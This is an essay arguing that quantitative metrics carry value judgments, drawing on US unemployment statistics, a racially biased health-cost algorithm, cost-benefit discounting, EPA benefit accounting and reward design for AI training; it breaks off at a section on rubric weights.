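# The belief that quantitative metrics are free of value judgment

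## What the belief claims and what "objective" can mean

A metric is a rule that assigns a number to cases so that people can compare, track or reward them. Examples include the unemployment rate, a school's average exam score and a hospital's death rate. Governments and firms like metrics partly because numbers seem to settle arguments that opinions prolong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin, who in 1883 called knowledge without numbers "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". Many people go further than Kelvin and believe that numbers involve no judgment about what matters. They think a pupil's test score is free of the preferences that shape a teacher's opinion of the pupil.

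In its strong form, the belief is that a metric contains no value judgment at all. In its weak form, it is that a metric contains fewer value judgments than a person's opinion about the same case. The strong form is easy to test, because one value judgment in one metric disproves it as a general claim. The weak form is less clear, because "fewer" could refer to the number of separate judgments or to how much room the person producing the number has for their own, and a metric can reduce one while increasing the other. For example, an exam's fixed marking scheme leaves the marker almost no room for judgment but may contain dozens of decisions about what deserves a point, while a headteacher's one-line verdict on the same pupil may rest on a single judgment.

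### Which values are at issue

A value judgment is a judgment about what is good, fair or worth having, rather than about what the facts are. It can be moral (nobody should suffer for another's convenience), prudential (a longer life is better for the person who lives it), political (the state should help the old before the young) or aesthetic.

Scientists also rely on cognitive values, the standards for a good theory, such as accuracy, scope and simplicity. Someone fitting a curve to data has to trade accuracy against simplicity, because a more complex curve can fit the points more closely, and the data alone don't determine how much of one to give up for the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of science tend to regard such choices as benign because they see cognitive values as signs of truth. Koskinen, in *Values and Objectivity*, recounts the philosopher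 Helen Longino's objection that a researcher's preference for simple theories may itself have political roots. Longino may well be right about some sciences, but the disputed choices in social metrics are usually more plainly political, such as whether a country should count housework as work.

In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, the philosopher of measurement Miguel Ohnesorge treats a choice as value-laden if and only if the evidence does not force it and it has morally significant consequences. Choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit is not value-laden, because the choice has no morally significant consequences. Choosing thermometers over people's impressions to measure global temperature is not value-laden either, because the evidence settles the matter. Choosing how to measure carbon emissions per country is value-laden. A statistician can assign the carbon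 from making a shirt to the country that produced it or to the country that bought it. Both definitions are purely descriptive, but they lead to different conclusions about which government should answer for the emissions.

A metric can contain a value judgment under this test even if nobody had a value in mind. An official may pick a cut-off because it is convenient, and it will still favour some people over others on grounds that didn't come from evidence. So saying that a metric contains a value judgment doesn't accuse anyone of bias or bad faith. The test also ties value-ladenness to use, since the consequences come from what people do with a number, and a definition that has little effect in a seminar may have serious effects in a statute.

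### The parts of a metric

Breaking a metric into its parts helps show where such choices enter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* describes the official U.S. unemployment rate in enough detail to cover every part.

| Part | What it settles | In the US unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the number should stand for | The loss to workers, families and the country when people who want work have none |
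| Proxy | The measurable quantity that takes the target's place | Answers from a sample of about 60,000 households about each member's recent activities |
| Boundary | Who or what is in the count | People aged 16 and over, outside institutions and the armed forces, who have a job or are seeking one |
| Weights | How much each case adds | Each person is one unit, so an hour of paid work a week makes someone as employed as forty hours do |
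| Time horizon | The period that matters | Work in one survey week; job search in the previous four weeks |
| Threshold | The cut-off between classes | Any paid work at all, or 15 hours unpaid in a family business, makes a person employed |

The Bureau illustrates its rules with fictional people. Linda, a stay-at-home mother, neither held a job nor looked for one last week, so she is not in the labour force. Lisa also spends most of her time on her home and children, but she counts as employed because she helps in her husband's software business all day Friday and Saturday, without pay. Both women do unpaid work for their families. The rule separates them by whether that work goes into a business, and no further fact about either woman would show that this is the right place to draw the line.

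### Four senses of "objective"

Defenders of a metric like this one would call it objective, and they would be right in several of the word's many senses. In *Objectivity*, a paper for child welfare professionals, Hardie (2016) describes a cluster of ideas: a reliable process, independence from whoever carries it out, convergence on one answer, transparency, and a licence to disregard anyone who still disagrees. Koskinen notes that the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed dropping the word because, in his view, speakers mostly use it to protect a claim from criticism.

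Four senses of "objective" matter most for metrics. A number is objective in the *factual* sense if it is true to the facts. It is objective in the *agreed* sense if different observers arrive at the same number. It is objective in the *rule-bound* sense if whoever produces it follows fixed steps and has no discretion. Historians call this mechanical objectivity, and Theodore Porter argues that it appeals to officials whose judgment the public does not trust. A number is objective in the *value-free* sense if no moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment went into it.

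These properties often occur together. Fixed rules produce agreement, and agreement is decent evidence of truth when the observers could easily have differed. But one property can be present without another, even when values are not at issue. Until 1994, according to Lumen Learning's *Measuring Unemployment*, interviewers for the American survey asked men whether they had done any work for pay or profit, and asked women what they had been doing for work, "keeping house or something else". Many women who were looking for paid jobs answered that they were keeping house, so the survey missed them. Interviewers who read the prescribed questions would have agreed on a result that was wrong by the survey's own definition of unemployment.

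Temperature is an example of successful measurement. A day in Durham, in the north of England, may feel really hot to a local and very cold to a visitor from Mexico, but both will accept that it was 21°C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses this example, also explains what had to be settled before they could agree. A thermometer converts the length of a column of fluid into a temperature by assuming a relation between the two, and nobody could check that relation without a thermometer they already trusted. Mercury, air and water thermometers gave different readings between the freezing and boiling points, so the three fluids could not all expand evenly. In Hasok Chang's history of the problem, investigators chose air because air thermometers agreed best with one another. That choice presupposed that a body has only one temperature at a time.

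The Durham reading of 21°C rests on assumptions, but they are cognitive, and no one is better or worse off because the temperature is given as 21°C rather than 69.8°F. The reading is factual, agreed, rule-bound and, for practical purposes, value-free.

A metric can easily lose the last of these. Suppose a school authority counts the days on which a classroom passes 30°C and closes any school that has five of them in a month. Anyone with a decent thermometer will get the same count, and the count will be correct. But the choice of 30 over 27 expresses a view about how much discomfort children should bear for the sake of a day's teaching.

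The unemployment rate goes further in the same direction. It does well on factual accuracy. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, nine times out of ten the survey estimate falls within about 300,000 of what a full count would give. It also does well on agreement. When the rate for November 2026 came out at 4.0%, one economist called the labour market report "awesomely strong", while Rainey (2026) observed in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate had fallen for the wrong reason, because the workforce had shrunk by about 178,000. They accepted the same figure but disagreed about whether the news was good, much as the two people in Durham did.

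The unemployment rate follows strict rules. Interviewers read out set questions, which never include whether someone is unemployed, and a computer applies the definitions to decide each person's status. The Bureau of Labor Statistics writes that these definitions "must be specific and objective to ensure uniformity of reporting". That is a fair use of "objective", but the reason the Bureau gives is uniformity, and it doesn't claim that the definitions are neutral about what matters.

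Quantitative metrics can hardly be free of value judgment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that 7.1 million Americans, or 4.1% of the labour force, were unemployed in October 2026. The official count excluded another 6.0 million people outside the labour force who wanted a job, because they had not actively looked for work in the previous four weeks or were not available to start. Adding them to both the unemployed and the labour force would give a rate of about 7.4%.

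The government itself publishes several such alternatives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026) lists six rates for May 2026. The lowest, 1.8%, covers only people out of work for 15 weeks or more. The highest, 8.1%, includes people who want a job and have looked within the past year, and part-timers who would rather work full time. The official rate that month was 4.3%.

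All six unemployment rates come from the same interviews, and each accurately measures what it defines, within sampling error. The interviews don't determine which one is *the* unemployment rate. Choosing among them requires a view about which kind of joblessness deserves a government's attention, such as long spells without pay or any unmet wish to work. Publishing all six is a safeguard because readers can see what a different choice would do, but newspapers and ministers still mostly quote one. The economist and philosopher Julian Reiss has argued that unemployment, inflation and national income figures are all value-laden in this way. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claims" for claims about things whose definition rests on a standard of what is good, such as health or well-being.

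### The slide from agreement to neutrality

People who believe that metrics are free of value judgment usually infer this from the fact that metrics are objective in the agreed and rule-bound senses. Two officials who have never met will classify Linda in the same way, and neither can bend the rule to help or spite her. People conclude from this that the classification involves no judgment about whether raising children is work.

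The premises are about the people who apply the metric, but the conclusion is about the metric's design, meaning what it counts, over what period, and with what cut-off. The conclusion follows only if value judgments enter a number solely through the person who applies the rule. That is roughly true of an opinion, where one person both sets the standard and applies it, which may be why the inference feels natural. With a metric, setting the standard and applying it are separate jobs, so the designer's choices still affect every case after the interviewer's discretion is removed.

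Agreement about a number doesn't show that it is free of value judgment. People tend to notice value judgments when someone disputes them, so a number that nobody disputes looks free of them. But observers can agree because they share a value, or because the rule forbids them to raise the disputed point. Hardie imagines a law that makes it an absolute offence to park in front of Buckingham Palace, with a sentence of two years and no mitigation, even for a driver who has run out of petrol. Courts would hardly ever disagree about a verdict, because the law would exclude almost everything a person might want to consider. It would still be hard to call that driver's two years in prison a value-free result.

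None of this refutes the weak form of the belief, because rules do remove some discretion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Nixon administration tied American social security payments to the consumer price index so that increases would be automatic, where before they had depended on political bargaining. This protected pensioners from the preferences of whoever held office that year. It also made their payments depend on the index's assumptions, including that whatever a consumer prefers is better for that consumer. Whether the payments then involved fewer value judgments, or only steadier and less visible ones, depends on what the defender means by "fewer".

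### Two sources of reward in AI training

Developers of AI systems also choose between opinions and recorded results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two of a language model's answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks by giving each answer a score. In the usual set-up, if two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Further training makes the language model more likely to give answers with high scores, which are the ones the reward model predicts the raters would have preferred.

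Outcome-based training replaces the raters with a record of what happened. The system writes software, solves an equation or makes a customer an offer, and a rule converts the result into a numerical reward. For example, the reward might be 1 if the software passes all its tests and 0 if it does not, or it might be the value of a sale. Training then makes the actions that earned more reward more likely, much as in RLHF. Developers call a reward verifiable when a program can compute it by checking the output against a fixed rule, test or answer, as with software tests. A sale or a renewed subscription is also an outcome, but it depends on the customer's decision, so a program cannot determine it from the output alone.

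## Choosing what to count

Most metrics that people use to judge or reward something contain a value judgment because someone had to choose what to count. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. A metric used to judge or reward stands for something that people want, its target.
2. Several measurable quantities could stand for the target, and they rank cases differently.
3. The facts about those quantities do not determine which ranking is preferable.
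4. So the choice of quantity rests partly on a judgment about what matters.

Suppose a school wants to pay its best teachers more. It could rank them by their pupils' average exam score, by how much the scores rose over the year, or by how many pupils passed. A teacher with a strong class may rank first for average score and last for improvement. Better data would make each ranking more precise, but the school would still have to decide which one to base pay on.

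### What a metric stands for

The premise that a metric stands for something people want applies only to numbers they use to judge or reward. An astronomer who records a star's brightness isn't hoping for a brighter star, so the argument does not apply to her catalogue.

Voters blame governments for high unemployment because they think joblessness hurts people. Someone could define unemployment as whatever the official rules count, which would make the rate correct by definition. But the rate would then measure only an arbitrary classification, and voters would have no reason to blame anyone when it was high.

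*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) warns computer scientists against treating a target and its proxy as the same thing. One of its examples is a kind of statistical model that many American school districts use to score teachers by changes in pupils' test results. A respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The model was much more likely to be measuring something else, or mostly noise, than an enormous one-year improvement in his teaching, which is what equating the score with his effectiveness would imply.

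### When the candidates disagree

Plausible proxies for a social target often rank cases differently. If they all produced the same ranking, the choice among them would not affect it, and so would not be value-laden by Ohnesorge's test.

In November 2026, for example, the American labour market looked better than in October by its unemployment rate, which fell, but worse by its number of jobs, which fell by 6,000. Economists had expected 90,000 new jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Hourly wages had risen by 3% over a year in which prices rose by about 3.7%, according to Rainey, so an hour's pay bought less than before. Carl Weinberg, the economist who called the report "awesomely strong", wrote that "We do not care about the decline in payrolls." He thought that most people who wanted work already had it. Evidence could show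 that he was wrong about that, but not whether voters should judge a government by how many jobseekers lack work, how many jobs exist or what wages will buy.

Different proxies can also give different results for the same person. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) considers an employer who uses past salary as a proxy for an employee's quality. Ranking people this way would build existing pay gaps between men and women, and between racial groups, into the measure of quality.

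### Health cost as a proxy for health need

The most thorough evidence comes from American health care. Many health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest of these tools. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

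Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm in full, but Obermeyer and colleagues had one algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, together with the patients' medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

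The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. It did not use race. The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

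Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 in a year and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but the researchers point to other obstacles to care identified in earlier work, including transport, demands from work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. The hospital was therefore treating a correct forecast of lower spending as a forecast of lower need.

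The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, on the same kind of data, and changed only what each model predicted. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

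| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the highest-risk group, which gets the hospital's places, nearly doubled between the first row and the last, even though all three models did reasonably well on all three outcomes and their predictions were highly correlated. This happened because proxies that rank most patients similarly can still differ on who ranks highest. A hospital that looked only at the models' overall performance and correlation might easily have concluded that it didn't matter which one it used.

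The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

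### Whether statistics can pick the proxy

A defender of neutral metrics could reply that this was a factual mistake. The hospital wanted to measure need, cost was a poor proxy for it, and statistical analysis exposed the error. Perhaps researchers could test every candidate metric this way and keep the best one without judging what matters.

Social scientists have methods for evaluating a measure. They assess its reliability, meaning whether it gives similar results for similar cases, and its construct validity, meaning how well it captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The right-hand column below adds what a tester must decide before checking each one.

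| Aspect of validity | What the tester checks | What she must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the results look plausible | What a plausible result would be |
| Content | Whether the measure covers the whole target and nothing else | What the target consists of |
| Convergent | Whether it agrees with established measures | Which measures to trust |
| Discriminant | Whether it is picking up something else | What the target should be unrelated to |
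| Predictive | Whether it predicts related outcomes | Which outcomes to use |
| Hypothesis | Whether it supports known claims about the target | Which claims to accept |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it | Which consequences are acceptable |

Evidence can settle many of the entries in that column, and the tests catch real errors. For instance, Britain's Universal Credit benefits system could count two monthly wages, paid on 30 March and 29 April, as £2,000 earned in a single month, and cut the claimant's benefit. A reliability check that moved the start of the month could have caught this without anyone having to decide how generous benefits should be.

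Testing a model, however, requires first choosing what counts as success. Obermeyer and colleagues compared models trained to predict total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, and each model's top group had the most of the outcome that model was trained to predict. A hospital's choice of model will therefore depend on whether it validates by cost or by illness. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, it scored their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

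Researchers disagree about whether the cost proxy would have passed a validity test. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that it would have passed a conventional evaluation, as a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach think it fails, because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Both conclusions can be right, since the first compares cost with the use of care and the second compares it with health.

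Newer tools automate the comparison without removing this problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity. It used data from only 1,024 patients to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and find which outcome produced the least racial bias. Reducing racial bias is a good goal for a health programme, but AEquity's developers had to choose it, and a developer who cared only about next year's budget would have run a different test.

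The defender is still partly right about the hospital. If the target is illness, it is a fact that total cost is a worse proxy than a count of chronic conditions. But whether illness should be the target remains open. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the programme existed partly to reduce costs, and a hospital with that aim has a decent case for predicting avoidable costs instead. Moving from avoidable costs to chronic conditions would raise the Black share of the top group from 21.0% to 26.7%. Those percentages come from medical records, which can't establish how a hospital should trade savings against care for its sickest patients.

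Jacobs and Wallach sometimes claim more than this argument supports. The documentation for COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, describes its approach as "an objective method". They reply that measurement always involves assumptions and "is thus never objective". But a thermometer reading also rests on assumptions, and they do not make it value-laden. Jacobs and Wallach make a better point about how COMPAS defines reoffending. It uses a new arrest within two years, which misses crimes that lead to no arrest and counts false arrests as crimes. Where police arrest one group more readily than another, the scores will reflect that difference.

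### Objectivity laundering

In *Objectivity Laundering*, an extract from the book *The Score* (2026), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen suggests why people overlook such choices. Someone makes a value-laden decision about what counts as health, education or success, and a lot of precise processing follows. The result looks free of human values, much as dirty money looks clean after enough legitimate transactions. Nguyen calls this objectivity laundering. People can do it without intending to deceive, and can do it to themselves.

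One way to make a value judgment look objective is to hide it inside a long calculation. Another is what Nguyen calls the "objectivity bait and switch", in which someone replaces a complex quality with a simpler one that is easier to measure objectively. In one of Nguyen's lectures, a student suggested that fitness and health posed no problem, because weight loss is objectively measurable. Nguyen asked when people had started thinking that health meant weight loss. Some of the class said afterwards that this was obvious, but that they had needed someone to point it out. The student was right that weight can be measured objectively, but had already made a value judgment by letting it stand for health.

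Wine scores show how the pursuit of agreement can change what gets counted. Professional tasters score wine out of a hundred and taste it without food, because a wine that is superb with roast chicken may be only decent with fried chicken. Excluding food makes the scores more stable, but many drinkers get much of their pleasure from how a wine goes with a meal. A drinker who shops by score has accepted, probably without noticing, that a consistent ranking matters more than how the wine goes with food.

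Nguyen also draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who argues that what counts as health depends partly on a person's interests. An Olympic sprinter may accept pain in later life in exchange for two years of peak performance, while a casual climber wants knees that will last into his sixties. On Barnes's view, what makes a knee healthy differs somewhat between them, although a crushed knee is bad for both.

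One could instead say that both athletes have the same standard of health, and that the sprinter is willing to sacrifice some of hers for a medal. But the argument about proxies holds either way. A doctor who ranks exercise plans by injury rate will favour the treadmill over the mountain trail. The doctor still has to judge whether avoiding injury matters more than the skills a trail runner develops, regardless of whether those skills are part of health or something worth trading health for.

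People often use a proxy simply because it is the only one with data. In Issues in Science and Technology (2024), Nguyen describes the US State Department's reports on sex trafficking, in which the department for years judged countries largely by how many traffickers they convicted. Trafficking is extremely hard to measure, but courts record convictions. A country that reduces poverty will usually reduce trafficking too, but it can then look as though it is failing because it has fewer traffickers to convict.

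Nguyen also recalls asking a researcher how a team building AI to make "good art" had defined its goal. The team used hours of engagement on Netflix, and offered to switch if anyone could produce a large dataset with a better definition. That reply fairly answers why they chose engagement over some other dataset, but it doesn't explain why they should optimise for engagement rather than admit that they had no adequate measure of good art.

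### Unemployment, prices and national income

Official economic statistics involve the same sort of choice, even though expert agencies produce them carefully. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the American unemployment rate, it doesn't count reading job advertisements or taking a training course as looking for work. It gives the factual reason that these activities cannot by themselves connect a jobseeker with an employer.

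That reason makes sense if the aim is to learn how many people are competing for jobs right now, but less so if it is to learn how many suffer from a lack of work. Someone who stops applying because she thinks employers discriminate against her is no longer officially counted as unemployed, and the unemployment rate falls slightly. If she wants a job, could take one and has looked within the past year, the Bureau calls her a discouraged worker and includes her in some of its broader rates.

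A consumer price index that tracks the cost of living is meant to show how much more a person must spend to be as well off as before. That requires a standard of being well off, and the index assumes that consumers are better off with whatever they prefer. Suppose a smoker spends $100 a month on cigarettes and $100 on vegetables. If she keeps buying the same things, a 10% rise in the price of either adds $10 to her cost of living. Someone who thinks smoking is bad for her might deny that the two price rises harm her equally, especially if the higher price of cigarettes leads her to quit. Deferring to people's preferences may well be the right policy for a statistical agency, but it is still a view about what is good for people.

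Reiss's *In Defense of Alternative Facts* concludes that nobody can establish even a claim like "The current inflation rate is 2%" without value judgments. This is right if "the inflation rate" means how much more it costs to live equally well, but too strong if it means only the output of a published formula, which a clerk could compute without making value judgments.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists' disputes about policy came mostly from different predictions, which better evidence could in principle reconcile. In *Thick Concepts and Irreducibly Evaluative Disagreement*, Perry uses inflation rates to argue that evidence is less likely to settle a disagreement that is itself about values. Two economists who disagree about whether to respect a smoker's preferences could agree on every price in the country and still want different price indices.

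Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of national income, adds up the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, but it leaves out most unpaid work at home. If two neighbours each look after their own children, they add nothing to GDP. If each pays the other $20,000 a year to look after the other's children, GDP rises by $40,000, although the children may get exactly the same care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Reiss's objection that national income measures treat countries that exchange more on markets as richer than countries where households or the government provide the same things. Statisticians have a good practical reason to leave out care at home, since it has no recorded price. But a politician who uses GDP to rank countries by how well off they are will still place a country where parents pay for childcare above an otherwise identical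 country where they provide it themselves.

### Quantities that do not depend on anyone's interests

Nguyen grants that people can measure some quantities, such as inches, pounds and calories, with complete objectivity, because these do not vary with what anyone cares about. A bag of flour has the same mass whatever its owner plans to do with it. When an engineer asks whether a lorry is too heavy for a bridge, she wants to know the lorry's mass itself, so she doesn't have to choose among rival proxies.

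The argument applies again when such a quantity stands for something else. A patient who loses five kilograms of muscle during an illness meets the same weight-loss target as one who loses five kilograms of fat through exercise. Even a scale accurate to the gram would not help the doctor tell which of them was doing well. An AI developer's count of passed tests or retained customers can be perfectly accurate and have the same limitation.

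Jacobs and Wallach use height as an example. A kitchen designer can measure a client's standing height almost without error and set the worktop to match, but a client who uses a wheelchair won't be able to reach it.

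## Putting different goods on one scale

The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm ended up with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Any index that combines the two has to set how many dollars of savings should offset one more chronic illness, and deciding to count both doesn't settle that number. The same is true of any single score that covers more than one thing people want.

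### Numbers that label and numbers that compare

Sociologists call this commensuration. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define it as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". Prices are the most familiar case. A haircut and a bag of rice have little in common, but if the haircut costs $30 and the rice costs $3, one haircut trades for ten bags.

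Many numbers only label things. Bus route 40, for example, isn't twice as good as bus route 20. But people can later use labels to make comparisons. A hospital's code for a hip fracture identifies the patient's condition, and once an insurer attaches a payment to every code, the hospital can compare a hip fracture with a case of pneumonia in dollars.

To make things comparable, someone has to choose a unit and get everyone to report in it. People who use the finished number rarely see this work. *A Sociology of Quantification* (Espeland and Stevens, 2008) treats it as one of five dimensions of quantification.

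### How the weight decides the winner

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI customer service assistants. Assistant A resolves 90% of requests and satisfies 70% of customers. Assistant B resolves 80% and satisfies 85%. The company wants one score for each, so it gives resolution a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and gives satisfaction the remaining 1 − *w*:

- Score of A = 90*w* + 70(1 − *w*) = 70 + 20*w*
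- Score of B = 80*w* + 85(1 − *w*) = 85 − 5*w*

A scores higher than B only if 70 + 20*w* is more than 85 − 5*w*, so *w* must be above 0.6. At a weight of 0.5, A scores 80 and B scores 82.5, while at 0.7, A scores 84 and B scores 81.5.

Assistant A resolves ten more requests out of every hundred than assistant B but leaves fifteen fewer customers satisfied. Choosing a weight to combine the two measures means judging whether that is a good trade. Further testing of the assistants would not reveal how much a resolved request matters compared with a satisfied customer.

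The company could base the weights on data by studying how strongly resolution and satisfaction each predicted whether past customers renewed their contracts. This would be real evidence, and the approach is sensible for many companies, but it makes the score a measure of likely renewal. The only broadband provider in a valley would find that satisfaction hardly affects renewal, because its customers have nowhere else to go, but it could still think it owed them decent service.

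The result of weighting measures equally depends on their units, so equal weights are not a neutral default. On the raw percentages, equal weights favour B. Analysts often rescale each measure first, so that the best candidate gets 100 and the worst gets 0. A would then have 100 for resolution and 0 for satisfaction, B would have the reverse, and equal weights would produce a tie.

Adding the two figures is also a choice, because it lets a strong result make up for a weak one. If the company judged each assistant by its weaker figure, it would pick B, 80 to 70, without using weights.

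The choice of weight doesn't always change the result. A third assistant that resolved 92% of requests and satisfied 86% of customers would beat both A and B whatever the weight. Two managers who disagree about whether *w* should be 0.2 or 0.5 can still agree on B. The value judgment changes the result only when each candidate is better on some measure and people's weights fall on both sides of the threshold.

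### Burying the values

The weight is easy to see in the example, but in practice it is often part of a much longer calculation. Nguyen calls this form of objectivity laundering "burying the values", and takes an early case from the historian Mary Poovey. Double-entry bookkeeping gave merchants strict rules for processing their accounts, which anyone could check. But merchants had no rule for what value to enter for their stock, and readers trusted the books because everything after that entry was so orderly.

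Another of Nguyen's cases comes from Theodore Porter. The US National Park Service justifies spending on its parks with cost-benefit analyses, which add up a project's gains and losses in dollars. Analysts can project the profits of nearby businesses fairly objectively, but they also need a dollar figure for what visitors gain from being in the park. A 1948 analysis used 12.5 cents per visitor per day.

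A hypothetical road costs $200,000 a year and brings a million extra visitor days. If the profits of local shops are ignored, the road fails a cost-benefit test when each visitor day is valued at 12.5 cents ($125,000 in total) but passes when each is valued at 25 cents ($250,000).

Economists can estimate what people would pay for a good that has no price, so Nguyen's statement that the park figure had no objective basis is a little too strong as a general claim about such figures. Economists make these estimates even for the risk of death. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, describes the method. If people will pay $10 on average to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, then 100,000 of them will together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum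 the value of a statistical life, and they infer it from surveys and from everyday choices, such as whether to buy a safer car.

A willingness-to-pay estimate describes what people would pay. Using it to set how much a park visit or a lower risk of death *should* count is a value judgment. A rich visitor can pay more than a poor one for the same afternoon in the woods, so an analyst who doesn't adjust for income gives the rich visitor's afternoon more weight.

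Cost-benefit analyses also need a discount rate, which is how much less a dollar is worth for each year one waits for it. In Nguyen's example, a chocolate factory needs $1,000 now and will return $1,100 in a year. With a discount rate of *r*, the return is worth 1,100/(1 + *r*) dollars today, so the investment is worth making only if the rate is below 10%. At 5% the return is worth about $1,048, and at 20% it is worth about $917. (Nguyen gives $880 for the 20% case, which is $1,100 with 20% taken off, but the investment fails either way.)

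Nguyen calls the choice of discount rate a value decision in every case. For a private investor, it may be mostly a matter of fact, because if she can safely earn 12% elsewhere, the factory is a bad deal. The claim fits governments better, because the people who pay for a public project are often not the people who benefit. Economists can forecast people's wealth a century from now, which matters because a dollar may do less good for someone richer, but they can't use a forecast to determine whether someone's welfare should count for less because she will be born later.

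Over long periods, the discount rate can matter more than anything else in the calculation. A $1 million benefit that arrives in a hundred years is worth about $52,000 today at a rate of 3%, and about $1,150 at 7%.

### What a missing item weighs

Leaving an item out of a sum has the same effect on the total as giving it a weight of zero. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recently made a large omission of this kind. For decades, under presidents of both parties, it had estimated how many deaths and illnesses its air pollution rules would prevent, and had put a dollar value on preventing them. In January 2026, in its economic analysis of new emission limits for gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". PM2.5 is fine particulate matter, which people breathe deep into their lungs. The agency still reports emissions in tons.

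The turbine rule is small, but it shows the omission's effect clearly. It tightens the limits for some turbines and loosens them for a type of large, efficient turbine that burns less fuel but emits more nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles. The agency assumed that companies would build between two and four of the efficient turbines, because it didn't know the actual number. The last column below gives the sum of its yearly emission estimates.

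| Efficient turbines built | Net savings at a 3% discount rate | Net savings at a 7% discount rate | Nitrogen oxides, 2025–2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $33.8 million | $6.0 million | About 765 tons less |
| Four | $87.0 million | $27.5 million | About 220 tons more |

The discount rate makes a big difference because the savings come from thirty years of lower fuel bills. The difference between the rows is more troubling, because the rule looks better in dollars when companies build four of the efficient turbines, which is also when pollution goes up. The total includes the fuel savings but not the health effects of the extra emissions. A separate table lists the tons of emissions, but readers have no way to compare them with the dollars.

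The EPA argues that its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". They often relied on an average benefit per ton of pollution, although a ton does much more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. The agency also considers the health effects of low concentrations especially uncertain. In Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), a spokesperson said that not monetizing a health impact is different from not considering or valuing it. That is true of the agency's decisions as a whole. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* points out that the law still requires the EPA to set national air quality limits based on public health, without regard to cost.

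Uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to publish a wide range, but the benefit should count as zero in the dollar total only if zero is a plausible best estimate. Resources for the Future replies that the EPA had published ranges for decades and that outside scientific panels had repeatedly supported its methods. It also objects that the agency still includes compliance costs in dollars, although they are uncertain too.

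The omitted item can be very large. When the EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024, it estimated that every dollar spent could bring up to $77 in health benefits in 2032. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, the benefits would be more than seven times the cost.

No agency can price everything, so every cost-benefit analysis gives some things a weight of zero. This is often harmless because the missing item is too small to change which option comes out best. Clean air is usually large enough to change the result. According to Resources for the Future, fewer deaths from ozone and fine particles have made up most of the benefits of all US federal regulation in recent decades.

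### Rubric weights for AI answers

AI developers need to weight different qualities when they score answers that have no single correct version. A program can check a sum against an answer key, but a reply to a worried parent can be accurate and frightening, or reassuring and incomplete.

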